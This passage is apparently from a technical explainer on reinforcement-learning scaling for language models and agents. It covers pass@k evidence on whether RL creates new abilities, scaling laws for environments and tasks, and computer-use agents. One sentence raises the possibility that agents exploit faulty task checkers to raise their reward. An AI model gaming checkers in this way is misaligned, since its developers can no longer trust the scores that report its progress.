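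Ord's comparison fairly describes OpenAI's early reasoning models on one mathematics competition, but it is a poor basis for predicting when more RL will stop improving results. It is also hard to predict the rest of a training curve from its early part. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 updates of two training runs, then continued training to 350 updates. The model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were much less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

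### Whether RL creates abilities

RL can raise a score by teaching a model something new or by making it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. To tell these apart, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models' pass@k before and after RL, using many attempts per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

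Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After RL, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score with one attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶), while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and images, but the original models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

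Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in another set and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that RL had made existing abilities more reliable but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new abilities.

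Longer training has given different results. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solutions that the original model could not find. In the chess experiments, RL mostly reinforced moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it also raised the likelihood of correct moves that the model had almost never made. Yet for most of the larger chess models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts hardly rose.

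Cheng and colleagues found both effects in the same model. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, RL raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On problems from the 2024 AIME, RL raised the score with one attempt but lowered it with 1,024.

Across 240 problems, the model used fewer different strategies per problem after RL than before, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at that problem. In one programming problem, the original model compared every pair of positions, while the trained model often used a faster search.

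Sixteen attempts by the original model are too few to prove that a strategy was new. If the original model used the strategy once in 10,000 attempts, there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, RL can increase or reduce the number of problems solved just by changing how often the model picks existing strategies. Much of the dispute is therefore about how rare an ability must be before it counts as missing.

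### What this means for RL alone in 2017

Whether a rare ability is useful for training depends on how many attempts the developer can run. Before RL, the model in the BoxNet experiment solved 3.8% of problems on the first attempt, about a million times the success rate of the blind clicker that has to press three buttons in order. Neither side of the dispute has tested RL from a success rate as low as the clicker's.

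If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, more RL compute could not have replaced pretraining for the World of Bits agent, which had almost no ability on the harder pages. Even if RL can also build new abilities, it needs some initial successes to learn from.

Games show that RL can build abilities from scratch when rewards come early enough. OpenAI Five, for example, started with random weights, so its skill at Dota 2 must have come from training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used 10¹⁹ FLOP to train an agent that scored a record 54.0% on Craftax, a survival game. That is at least ten times the estimated compute for the whole MiniWoB suite, but tiny by the standards of 2026. The paper also found that the best network size grew predictably with compute.

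RL alone might therefore have achieved much more on web pages in 2017 if the agent had received partial credit or had started on easier versions of each task. Shen and colleagues consider a random start impractical for language-model reasoning because so few of the many possible outputs earn a reward. A web agent that has to write free text would face the same problem.

### Whether the curves apply to computer use

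Nearly all the evidence on ceilings, reasoning length and new abilities comes from mathematics and code. Khatri and colleagues left the study of agents that take many steps to future work, and Yue and colleagues suggested that practice in interactive environments might produce the new abilities they had failed to find. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that computer-use scores rise with scale, but the model, tasks and infrastructure were scaled up together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RL compute.

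The curves would apply to desktops only if checking a task there were nearly as reliable as checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Experts disagreed with ScaleCUA's checkers on 22 of 100 attempts, so a rising reward there could partly mean that agents are getting better at exploiting faulty checkers. Developers would also need enough different programs for practice to remain useful.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the value of variety by training Qwen models on mathematics, programming, websites and apps. They separately increased the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task, by up to 32-fold. In each case they fitted

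loss = L∞ + K × D^(−α)

where the loss is −log(success rate), D is the quantity they increased, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. A higher α means faster improvement. The table shows their results for agents that use apps and other tools.

| Quantity | α | Removable loss eliminated by a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.45 | 65% |
| Tasks | 0.27 | 46% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.13 | 26% |

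Each percentage refers only to the loss that the quantity in that row can remove, so the percentages aren't a direct comparison of total gains. But the order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject that the team tested. Most of the benefit of new environments came from entirely new apps, sites or code repositories, and changing the content within an existing one helped very little.

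Of the three increases, only adding attempts used much more compute, because the team kept the amount of training nearly constant when it added environments or tasks. So a developer who increases RL compute without adding variety is adding attempts, which had the lowest exponent of the three. If the trends held far beyond the tested range, 100,000 times as many attempts would eliminate 78% of the loss that more attempts can remove, while 32 times as many environments would eliminate 79% of the loss that more environments can remove. This supports OpenAI's original bet on variety in Universe, at least for agents that start from a pretrained model.

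*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for agents that call software tools. The team trained 849 models on different mixtures of generated tasks and found that, with larger budgets, adding new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks for the same tools. They used supervised fine-tuning because RL for every mixture would have taken too much compute, which helps explain why so few RL curves exist for agents.

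Model size matters for agents too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), models trained with the same partial-credit reward succeeded on 33.1% of travel-planning tasks at 1.5 billion parameters and 62.8% at 7 billion.

The comparison is least certain for long tasks. According to *Elastic Horizon* (2026), earlier work on RL found that longer tasks change the scaling law's coefficient but not its exponent. If this holds for desktop tasks, a long workflow would need more compute than a short one to reach any given level of performance, but a tenfold increase in compute would bring the same proportional improvement in both. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns against assuming a universal multiplier for length, because the noise in the training signal also depends on the policy and on how its actions are related.

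Developers save some of this compute by starting with short attempts. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent that gets a few tool calls early in RL and up to 75 later, because extra calls at the start mostly prolong failures. *KLong* (2026) covers tasks that can take more than 12 hours, which its developers considered too long for RL on complete attempts, so it extends the time limit in stages.
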